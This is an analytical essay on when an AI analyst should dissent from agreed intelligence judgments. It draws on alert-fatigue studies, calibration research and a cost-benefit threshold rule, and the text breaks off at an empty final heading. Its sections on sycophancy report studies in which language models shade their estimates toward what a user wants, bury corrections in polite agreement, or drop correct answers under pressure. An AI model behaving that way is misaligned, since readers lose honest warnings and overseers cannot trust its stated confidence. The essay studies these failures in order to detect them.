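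Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert. They followed six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But an earlier trial they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Managers of an AI channel therefore can't assume that an early response rate will last or that it will fall.

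*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a more recent case in which the response held up well. The alerts concerned common anti-inflammatory painkillers and patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Between 2020 and 2024 the number of alerts rose from 232 a year to 612, yet clinicians accepted 60 to 66 percent every year. They accepted only 40 percent when the patient had a record of earlier use of such drugs and 96 percent when there was none, presumably because they learned little from a warning about a drug the patient had already taken. There were only 2,361 alerts over the five years, so the study is weak evidence of what would have happened with thousands per clinician.

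Most other recent medical evidence is less encouraging. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that looked at alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four, and in some cases staff deliberately turned alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses partly rated themselves, so the study doesn't establish that the alerts were the cause.

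A lack of complaints can also mislead managers. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician called the record system's alerts ineffective and said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there." This person might seem content in a survey, even though the alerts had failed.

At the hospital in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the administration considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, without considering whether clinicians found it helpful. Staff were reluctant to add more alerts, but they rarely changed or retired the ones they had.

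### Weather warnings and air traffic alerts

Experiments, unlike hospital records, let researchers vary how often false alarms occur and measure the effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students act as managers deciding whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer advised most of the students, recommending salt to some when the chance of freezing reached 10 percent and to others only when it reached 20, 30 or 40 percent.

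At the 10 percent threshold, the computer recommended salt on 56 nights, 38 of which were false alarms. At 40 percent, it recommended salt on only 15 nights, with eight false alarms, but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students followed the advice most at the two middle thresholds and less at both extremes. They said they trusted the advice more as false alarms became rarer, even at 40 percent, where they followed it less. So their reported trust was a poor measure of how they used the advice.

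InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers called the effect significant but moderate. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no reliable difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling students the chance of freezing along with the advice improved their decisions and their compliance. The experiment covered only false alarm rates between 53 and 68 percent, so we can't tell from the results how people would respond if one in ten recommendations were a false alarm.

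Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar benefit from probabilities in a game where students could either pay a fixed cost or risk losing a larger sum. The students knew the average risk, so one choice was the sensible default, and a forecast was most useful when it gave them a reason to switch to the other. When the forecast was only a recommendation to switch, they followed it 62 percent of the time in one version of the game and 68 percent in another. When it gave the probability of a loss instead, they switched in 88 and 94 percent of the cases where they should have, respectively.

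False alarms made students less willing to depart from the default in later rounds, especially when they had seen only recommendations. They did not make students less willing to follow a forecast that favored the default. This is a problem for dissent because the agreed judgment is the reader's default, and a dissent is always a reason to depart from it. A reader who has lost faith in the AI will fall back on the agencies' view. Bolton and Katok also explained to students how the game's designers worked out the recommendations, but found little sign that the explanation could replace the probability itself.

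Air traffic control provides the best evidence against a simple link between false alarms and fatigue. Controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to examine 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to leave a true alert unanswered and no slower to respond, and aircraft there did not come too close more often.

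Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the aircraft. The alert was a backup to their own monitoring, which may be why false alerts did so little harm. But the finding comes from only five facilities, and a false alert share of 47 percent is low compared with some places. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports on a West African system where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false. There is little reason to expect the result of Wickens and colleagues to hold there.

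### The reviews that followed every estimate

American intelligence agencies also experienced alarm fatigue in the 1950s. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office that produced intelligence estimates, recalled that it began with a success. In 1952, while trying to predict how an embargo or blockade would affect China, the agencies realized how little they knew about the Chinese economy. Kent's office listed the gaps in a review called a post-mortem. The agencies' leaders took it seriously and assigned research to fill the gaps, and Kent thought their understanding of China improved greatly.

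In 1954 the heads of the agencies asked for such reviews twice a year, and in 1955 they required one with every estimate. The staff produced 78 in 1957 and 1958. By then the reviews had begun to repeat the same gaps, which everyone knew about and hardly anyone could fill. Intelligence collectors already had more requests than they needed, and a separate list of priorities covered much of the same material. Kent came to see the reviews as a perfunctory nuisance and was relieved when his office could stop writing them.

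This is only one man's recollection, and he had reason to be tired of the reviews because he headed the office that had to write them. But the gaps were apparently real. More accurate reviews would not have helped, because the reviews contained nothing new and called for things nobody could do. There were also only about three reviews a month, far fewer than the reminders Ancker's clinicians saw in a single day.

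### How far this applies to a written dissent

A clinician can dismiss an alert with a click, and doing so can quickly become a habit. Dismissing a dissent in an intelligence paper is less likely to become a reflex, because a dissent gives reasons and doesn't interrupt anyone. But each dissent takes much longer to deal with. If reading and weighing one takes ten minutes, the looser AI's 135 dissents would take more than 22 hours and the stricter AI's 49 about eight, not counting the time to check the evidence or write an answer. Dissents are therefore likely to become a problem at far lower numbers than hospital alerts.

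The reasons given in a dissent should offer some protection against the effects of past false alarms. An alarm bell sounds the same every time, but a dissent that cites a newly discovered forgery can persuade a reader who rejected the last ten. The reader has to get as far as the forgery, though, and busy people decide what to read from a heading or a label. If they come to see "AI dissent" as a waste of time, they will skip the dissent without reading its reasons. Senior officials also rely on staff to choose what they see, so an assistant may tire of the dissents and stop passing them on without the official noticing.

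How well readers can check a dissent for themselves also matters. Analysts coordinating a draft are somewhat like the air traffic controllers. They know the subject and can look at the evidence, so they may tolerate a fairly high share of false alarms. A president or cabinet secretary is more like the student deciding whether to salt the roads on a computer's advice, and will probably be less forgiving. This is a reason to let the AI object more freely to analysts than to policymakers.

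Feedback is a larger difference. The students learned every night whether the roads had frozen, but an estimate may take years to prove right or wrong, and some never clearly do. Policymakers will often move on before they know whether a dissent was a false alarm, so they are more likely to judge the AI by whether its dissents seem useful or predictable. Kent noticed something similar with human dissents. When the Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it would dissent from any suggestion that the Soviets had little interest in building one, and he found it hard not to connect the dissents to the funding. An AI has no budget to defend, but readers could come to discount its dissents too if it always took the more alarming view.

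Slow feedback could also make misses count for more than false alarms. When a judgment fails badly, there will probably be an inquiry into why the AI didn't object, but hardly anyone will review its objections to judgments that proved sound. Managers may then lower the threshold for dissent after every famous failure, without noticing how much attention the extra dissents take up.

The advice to state a probability seems worth following now. It helped in both experiments, it takes the reader a few seconds, and an AI has to estimate the probability anyway to apply a threshold for dissent. But the students received probabilities that were accurate or nearly so. An AI that printed "70 percent" on dissents that proved right a third of the time might lose readers' trust faster than one that gave no number.

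The findings on repetition probably carry over best, because they appear both among Ancker's clinicians and in Kent's office, and a reader can spot a repeated dissent at once without knowing whether it is right. An AI could avoid repetition by tracking what each reader has seen. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested a version of this with 114 people monitoring four simulated drones. One voice assistant announced every problem in full, while the other shortened or skipped what people knew from a briefing and used the time for other problems. People with the second assistant detected more problems, and detected them sooner, without reporting more mental effort.

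For the Russia and China assumption, that would mean one full dissent, then a short reference to it in later papers unless the evidence changed. But Das and colleagues gave the briefings themselves, so their assistant had good information about what people knew. An intelligence agency knows which papers it sent to an official, but not which ones the official read.

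## Measuring how strongly the AI disagrees, and whether its confidence can be trusted

A probability attached to a dissent helps readers only if the probability is accurate. The AI has to compare its own estimate with the agencies' and express the difference in a form that managers can rank. Its probabilities also have to match how often the predicted events happen, and they must not change to suit the reader.

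### The official probability bands

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the standards for analysis in all US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued it and has since amended it. Analysts who state a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms, both tied to the same seven probability ranges.

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
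|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A change of band is a poor measure of disagreement because the bands vary so much in width. If the agencies put an event at 54 percent and the AI puts it at 56, they use different words for nearly the same view. If the agencies say 56 percent and the AI says 79, both would write "likely", although the AI's estimate of the chance that the event won't happen is less than half the agencies' (21 percent versus 44).

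A two-band gap means more. "Unlikely" and "likely" are at least ten percentage points apart and fall on opposite sides of an even chance. "Roughly even chance" and "very likely" are at least 25 points apart.

Often the agencies will give a probability term without a number. If they write "likely", which covers 55 to 80 percent, and the AI puts the chance at 45 percent, the gap could be from 10 to 35 points. The AI can record the smaller figure as a minimum and ask the drafters during coordination what number they meant. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* proposes four probability bands instead of seven. Analysts would have fewer terms to choose from, but each term could hide a larger disagreement.

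### Squared gaps and logarithms

If *p* is the agencies' probability and *q* is the AI's, the simplest measure of disagreement is the squared gap, (*q* − *p*)². The main alternative is logarithmic:

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

If the AI's probability is right, both measures give the average extra penalty for relying on the agencies' probability instead. One uses a scoring rule based on squared error, and the other uses a logarithmic scoring rule.

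| Agencies → AI | Squared gap | Logarithmic measure | Change of term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 60% | 0.09 | 0.192 | unlikely → likely |
| 56% → 79% | 0.053 | 0.117 | none |
| 54% → 56% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | roughly even chance → likely |
| 90% → 95% | 0.0025 | 0.017 | very likely → border of almost certain |
| 1% → 6% | 0.0025 | 0.059 | almost no chance → very unlikely |

The squared gap is the same for any five-point change. But a rise from 1 to 6 percent makes an event six times as likely, while a rise from 90 to 95 percent only halves the chance that it fails to happen. The logarithmic measure scores the first rise about three and a half times as high as the second. The logarithmic measure therefore suits warnings of rare disasters, where an official who hears that a coup has a 1 percent chance may do nothing, but at 6 percent may start planning an evacuation.

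The drawback is that the logarithmic measure gives a lot of weight to differences that are hard to verify. Showing that an AI's 6 percent isn't really 1 percent would take about a hundred resolved forecasts at that level. The measure also becomes infinite if the agencies' probability is zero, though the directive's scale avoids this by stopping at 1 and 99 percent.

Extreme probabilities need strong evidence. The National Intelligence University says it would be nonsensical, for example, for analysts to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this judgment. Likewise, an AI shouldn't move to 97 percent because of one doubtful report.

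Managers could rank disagreements about rare, grave events by the logarithmic measure and other disagreements by the squared gap. Readers don't need either score, because "the agencies estimate 1 percent and the AI estimates 6 percent" is clearer than a logarithmic score of 0.059. Neither measure includes the stakes, but the rule for setting the threshold accounts for them.

### Disagreements that don't start as numbers

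An AI may also object to how the agencies reached a judgment, since a draft can fall short of the directive's standards on sources, assumptions, alternative hypotheses or reasoning.

The AI can often express such a flaw as a gap by estimating how far the probability would move without the flaw. Suppose the agencies put an event at 70 percent, partly because of a source that the AI is 80 percent sure is a fabricator. Without that source, the AI would put the event at 40 percent. Its overall estimate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46 percent, a gap of 24 points. If it also reports the 80 and 40 percent figures, the drafters can see whether they disagree with it about the source's honesty or about how much the source matters.

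A missing hypothesis is harder to score because the agencies never gave it a probability. For example, a draft might explain a troop movement as either an exercise or a bluff, while the AI assigns a 25 percent chance that it is preparation for an attack. Treating the omission as zero would make the logarithmic measure infinite. The AI could instead assume 1 percent, the bottom of the official scale. The disagreement then scores about 0.6, three times as much as a move from 30 to 60 percent. That seems reasonable, since the reader would otherwise not hear about the possibility.

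Sometimes the AI will accept the agencies' conclusion for other reasons but find that their evidence doesn't support it. The gap is then zero, and the AI is objecting to their analytic confidence. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, and an AI should also keep its objections to the two separate. Some judgments explain the past, such as why a government purged its generals, and may never have an outcome to check. The AI can only name the flaw in these judgments and list the other judgments that depend on it.

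### How well calibrated human analysts are

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. An agency can test this by grouping past forecasts by their stated probability and comparing each group with what happened. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) defines the expected calibration error as the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency across ten equal probability ranges, giving more weight to ranges with more forecasts. This average can hide errors in the range that matters. If an AI dissents only when its dissent probability is above 60 percent, good calibration at 10 percent doesn't show that its dissents can be trusted.

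Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who says "30 percent" every day in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Forecasters also need discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

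In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) used these tools on 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts scored 0.074, while always stating the average frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered the score from that baseline by 0.182, and their calibration errors raised it by 0.016. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases.

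The analysts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. They were more underconfident on difficult forecasts and on those that mattered more to policymakers. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 2,013 forecasts stated in words and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

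They also corrected the numbers in the 2014 study afterward with the formula

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ),

where *f* is the original forecast and *t* the corrected one. An exponent *a* above 1 pushes forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent. With *a* = 2.2, the average error fell from 12.7 to 4.2 points. A simplified version that kept to the unit's own scale moved 75 percent to 90 and 25 percent to 10, and worked almost as well. Overconfident forecasts need an exponent below 1. At *a* = 0.5, for instance, a forecast of 90 percent becomes 75. Anyone who fits an exponent to past forecasts should then test it on others.

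Human underconfidence makes dissent harder to measure. If cautious analysts say 75 percent when their record supports 90, an AI that says 90 will repeatedly appear to disagree with them, even though both read the evidence the same way. An agency could avoid this by correcting its analysts' numbers before comparing them with the AI's. Few agencies could do so now because, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, most intelligence organizations don't track their forecasting accuracy.

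### How well AI forecasts world events

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as professional forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval in which both answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

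The scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point deficit on yes-or-no questions means that when the professionals gave 70 percent to what happened, the bots typically gave it about 57 percent. With a deficit of 0.26 points, the bots gave it 69.8 percent. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a different benchmark. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. FutureEval avoids that problem because its professionals compete again each season.

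Neither result shows how well calibrated the raw models are. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that most of the winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration and cap extreme probabilities. An agency would probably need to do the same.

Intelligence judgments are also harder to score than contest questions, which organizers write to have clear answers. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected had ambiguous outcomes.

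An AI can also be calibrated overall and still overconfident when it disagrees with the agencies. For example, it might estimate an 80 percent chance for each of a set of events while the analysts estimate 40 percent. If the analysts know things that the AI doesn't, those events will probably happen less than 80 percent of the time, because the analysts' lower estimate is evidence too. Disagreements like these lead to dissent, so an agency should test the AI's calibration on them separately.

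### What a model's stated confidence is worth

A language model's confidence usually indicates which of its answers are more likely to be right, but it can be a poor estimate of how likely they are to be right. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models gave probabilities for a home win, draw or away win, and separately rated their confidence in each forecast. The probabilities were broadly calibrated, and the confidence ratings, though not calibrated, ranked the forecasts well. The models picked the right result 49.8 percent of the time in the group of forecasts with the lowest confidence ratings and 73.1 percent in the group with the highest.

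*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives a starker example. A model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of settling each one. Its estimates averaged 62 percent over 87 problems, but it settled only nine, or 10 percent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Yet when a settled problem was paired at random with an unsettled one, the model had given the settled one the higher estimate 71 percent of the time. The Canadian analysts scored 94 percent on the same measure, though on a different kind of task.

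The exponent formula couldn't have corrected these estimates, because it leaves 50 percent unchanged. The model gave 42 of the problems an average chance of 52.5 percent but settled only two of them. To match that result, a correction would have to divide the odds by about 22 as well as stretch or compress them. This would preserve the ranking of the estimates, which is the useful part.

A dissent probability is more like these self-assessments than like an ordinary forecast, because the AI is judging its own view against the agencies'. Until an agency has corrected the probability against real outcomes, managers can use it to decide which disagreements to review first, but they shouldn't print it as a percentage.

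### How sycophancy hides disagreement

Calibration tests can also miss sycophancy, the tendency of language models to move toward the views of the person they are talking to. Sycophancy would suppress dissent from judgments the reader is known to favor, where dissent may be most needed.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether models analyzing data shift their estimates toward the answer a user requests. They simulated hospital prices before and after a merger, so they knew that prices rose by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and not at all in three others. They gave the same data to 14 models and asked them either to determine the effect, to show that prices rose, or to show that they didn't. They ran each version 30 times with most models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when asked to show that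 prices didn't rise. The models that were most accurate when simply asked to determine the effect often shifted the most.

Newer models have replaced these. The request to "show" a result is also an instruction, which is stronger than knowing what a reader believes. The closest parallel in an agency is a manager who tells the AI to support a conclusion.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested more recent models with subtler pressure. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which somebody endorsed a wrong answer. Models followed the user fairly often, but they followed experts, reference works and groups of sources that agreed far more often. It made little difference whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer.

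Telling an AI that its dissent will go to a neutral office is therefore unlikely to help much, but leaving the reader's opinion out of its instructions might. The agreed judgment may influence the AI more than any reader does, because it carries the authority of all the agencies. The AI should therefore make its own estimate before it sees the judgment and again afterward. If its estimate falls from 80 percent to 45, managers can ask what evidence justified the change.

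The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often a model agrees with false statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with them 93 percent of the time under a casual prompt, 5 percent under a neutral one and 2 percent under one that cast the model as an expert. But telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable, since *SWAY* (2026) found that the instruction left the behavior largely unchanged in some models and made it worse in others.

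A model may also disagree so politely that nobody notices. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models correcting a false premise often mix the correction with hedges and words of agreement. It would help to use a fixed format in which every dissent opens with the sentence it disputes and the two probabilities.

### Overcorrection

Training a model to resist pressure can make it resist evidence too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these corrections.

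A tentative suggestion is weak evidence, so some of those refusals were defensible. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a fairer test, giving the model a reference passage that supported the right answer. They trained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to resist pressure to change its answers on a fact-checking task. It gave way to unsupported pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when it had the evidence. Training on both resisting pressure and responding to evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it.

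The pattern also appears in frontier models. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 98 percent of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct. Anyone who compared the models only on deference to users would choose Opus 5, and might get an AI that keeps dissenting after an analyst has shown it a better source.

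Questioning an AI's dissent before recording it could remove some false alarms, but it could also make the AI drop a good objection. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both effects by telling small models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When one model, Qwen3-4B, could give only a short reply, it abandoned 8 percent of its right answers and corrected 12 percent of its wrong ones. When it had room to reason, it abandoned 14 percent of its right answers but corrected 43 percent of its wrong ones. An attempt to stop it from giving way by altering its internal activity also eliminated nearly all the corrections.

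Lee derives a rule from these rates. If a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, a challenge raises accuracy when the share it initially had right is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76 percent. The looser and stricter AIs in the earlier example had precision of 30 and 61 percent, so at these rates a challenge would improve the mix of right and wrong dissents from either. But the rates come from quiz questions, and the rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, although a miss can be far worse.

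### Changing the reader's view while holding the evidence fixed

An agency can look for both distortions by giving an AI several versions of a paper, with the same evidence but different information about the reader. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses this design for international conflicts, changing only the user's nationality. It also includes a neutral description of the user, to separate a reaction to nationality from a reaction to any personal detail.

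The table uses invented dissent rates to show what the results might look like for four AIs.

| Version of the papers | Sound | Sycophantic | Reflexive objector | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No view stated | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reader hopes the judgments are right | 10% | 4% | 18% | 10% |
| Reader hopes they are wrong | 10% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| No view stated, strong new evidence for the judgments | 2% | 2% | 2% | 9% |

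The stubborn AI would pass a test that varies only the reader's view, because it looks as good as the sound one until new evidence arrives. If the AI moves toward the reader on half the judgments and away on the other half, the average rate may not change, so managers should also count how many individual judgments shift.

What the test tells the AI about the reader must not be evidence about the question being analyzed. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to provoke sycophancy may give the model a valid reason to change its mind. If the test describes the reader as a nuclear physicist who doubts that some tubes suit a centrifuge, the AI should take that into account. It is safer for the test to state what an official hopes than what an expert believes.

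### Why repeated runs are not independent opinions

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each version needs several runs. Averaging them gives a steadier estimate of the model's view. But all the runs share the same training and blind spots, and they may all be misreading the same report, so if 27 runs out of 30 object to a judgment, that doesn't mean it has a 90 percent chance of being wrong.

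Extra runs add little information when their errors are strongly correlated. Under a standard formula, if the errors of any two runs have a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent opinions. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, 30 runs are equivalent to about 1.2 independent opinions, and no number of runs could be equivalent to more than 1.25. A reader who saw "27 of 30 AI analysts dissent" would badly overestimate the weight of the objection.

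Using different models should help more, if they are good and don't all make the same mistakes. In FutureEval, the team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points.

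## Setting a threshold from stakes and confidence

Even with a trustworthy dissent probability for every judgment, managers have to decide how high it must be before they tell the reader about the disagreement. This threshold should fall as the stakes rise. A 30 percent chance that the agencies have misjudged a wheat harvest is probably not worth a minister's time, but the same chance that they have misjudged an attack almost certainly is. A short calculation shows how far the threshold should fall.

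### Deriving the rule

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p* is the dissent probability.
- *h* is the chance that the reader acts on the dissent.
- *G* is the loss that the reader avoids by acting if the dissent is right.
- *W* is the harm that acting does if the dissent is wrong.
- *c* is the cost of attention, meaning the reader's time plus any credibility that later dissents lose.

A reader who acts avoids *G* with probability *p* and suffers *W* with probability 1 − *p*, so the average benefit of acting is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*W*. The reader acts only some of the time but pays for the attention every time. The AI should therefore dissent when

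*h*[*pG* − (1 − *p*)*W*] > *c*.

Dividing by *h* and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*W* + *c*/*h*) / (*G* + *W*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If reading dissents took no attention, the threshold would be *W*/(*G* + *W*), which gives the 20 percent threshold in the road-salting experiment, where *W* was $1,000 and *G*, after paying for the salt, was $4,000. The term *c*/*h* is the attention readers use for each dissent they act on.

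Software designers have long reasoned this way. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz treated a program's choice to take the initiative as a decision under uncertainty, where the program must weigh the benefit of acting against the disruption to the user.

The table uses illustrative values of *W* = 20 and *c* = 6. The units are arbitrary, because multiplying *G*, *W* and *c* by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

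| What the agencies may have misjudged | *G* | Threshold if readers act on 30% of dissents | Threshold if they act on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trade negotiation | 30 | 80% | never worth dissenting |
| A coup in a partner country | 100 | 33% | 67% |
| A surprise attack | 1,000 | 4% | 8% |

The last column shows what happens if too many dissents cut *h* from 0.3 to 0.1. *c*/*h* rises from 20 to 60, and the threshold for the coup doubles. For the trade negotiation, even an error the analyst is certain of is no longer worth raising, because *G* is smaller than the attention it takes to get one dissent acted on. Managers who lower the threshold to catch more errors may therefore have to raise it later above its original level.

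The rule also assumes that readers act on right and wrong dissents equally often. Analysts coordinating a draft should act on right dissents more often than wrong ones, because they can check the evidence. If they act on 40 percent of right dissents and 10 percent of wrong ones, the threshold for the coup drops from 33 to 19 percent.

*G* is the loss that the dissent itself helps to avoid, which may be much less than what is at stake. If an official already doubts a judgment and has prepared for it to be wrong, a dissent adds little, even if the subject is nuclear war.

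### What attention costs

*c* may be the hardest of the five quantities to estimate. Counting dissents isn't enough, because some take more effort to read than others and some didn't need to reach the reader.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured how much effort AI agents demand of customers by asking them questions during a task. They counted one unit for each question, up to one more if it was hard to read, and up to one more if it was avoidable, for example because the customer had already answered it. A language model scored the questions. When human judges compared conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75 percent of the time. By the same logic, a dissent that repeats a caveat already in the intelligence paper should count as a greater burden than one of equal length that brings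 new evidence.

Zhang and colleagues didn't know how much users value their attention, so they calculated the value at which two ways of asking would be equally good. Managers can do the same for a dissent. With a dissent probability of 50 percent and *G* = 100, the expected benefit is 0.3 × (50 − 10) = 12 units. Managers then only need to judge whether the attention a dissent takes is worth more or less than 12 units, which is easier than naming an exact figure. But the customers in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how much an official would value that attention.

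In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) modeled how advice changes a person's willingness to follow later advice, rather than assuming a penalty for lost credibility.

In the simulation, a person makes a series of decisions. Without help, the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. At each step the AI either stays silent or gives advice, which is always correct. The person's engagement is the chance that they follow it. If the person would have been right anyway, the advice is redundant and engagement drops by 30 percent of its current level. Someone who starts fully engaged is down to 34 percent after three redundant pieces of advice. If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes one after ignoring advice or getting none, engagement recovers by 30 percent of the distance to its maximum.

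The AI can't see directly how engaged the person is, so it infers this from their decisions. It then looks several steps ahead and weighs the benefit of speaking now against the harm of having a less attentive listener later. With this strategy, the AI kept quiet in familiar situations, and people made 91 percent of decisions correctly in a run of 100, compared with 85 percent when the AI always advised and 77 percent when it never did.

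The size of the advantage depended on the settings. When engagement changed slowly, selective advice beat constant advice, 87 percent to 81 percent. When people often made mistakes even in familiar situations, the best strategy was to advise every time.

An AI analyst should therefore ask whether the reader would notice the problem without help. The model's numbers don't apply directly, because Steyvers and Mayer did not test it on people, and real dissents are sometimes wrong. The model also assumes that engagement rises when the AI stays silent and the person makes a mistake. In practice, readers rely less on an AI that misses problems, so an AI that followed the model literally would stay silent too often.

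Counting future losses can still help managers estimate *c*. Suppose an unhelpful dissent lowers the chance that a reader acts on each later dissent from 30 to 29 percent, and the reader will receive 20 more, each worth 30 units if acted on. The expected loss from reduced credibility is 0.01 × 20 × 30 = 6 units, which equals the full value of *c* in the table before adding any reading time.

### Whether the dissents are worth having at all

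An AI can detect errors well and still leave its readers worse off. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) showed this for software that watches a robot arm and raises an alarm when it predicts the robot will fail. In one part of the study, an alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task. This saved time if the robot was going to fail, but wasted a good attempt if it wasn't.

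They calculated the false alarm rate at which the waste from stopping successful runs cancels out the savings from stopping failing ones. In their simulated tasks, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would only break even if it stopped 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the successful runs. One monitor that they tuned to a nominal 5 percent false alarm rate did worse than never intervening. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but none of the 15 that tested whether acting on their alarms beat doing nothing.

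The limit was so low because a correct alarm saved only the remaining time in an attempt that was going to fail, while a false one forced a reset and a whole new attempt. Dissents can have a better ratio of benefit to harm. With *G* = 100 and the earlier values, a justified dissent gains *hG* − *c* = 24 units on average, and a false alarm loses *hW* + *c* = 12.

We can apply these figures to the two AIs that reviewed 1,000 judgments, 50 of them seriously wrong. The looser AI made 40 justified dissents, worth 960 units, and raised 95 false alarms, which did 1,140 units of harm. The stricter AI made 30 justified dissents, worth 720 units, and raised 19 false alarms, which did 228 units of harm. The looser AI caught more errors, but its readers would have been better off without it because it did 180 units more harm than good.

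A set of dissents with similar stakes breaks even when its precision equals the threshold, here 33 percent. The looser AI's precision is 30 percent, just below the threshold, and the stricter AI's is 61 percent, well above it. But if serious errors occurred in only ten of 1,000 cases, the stricter AI's precision would be only 23 percent, and it too would do more harm than good.

### When unlikely catastrophes fill the channel

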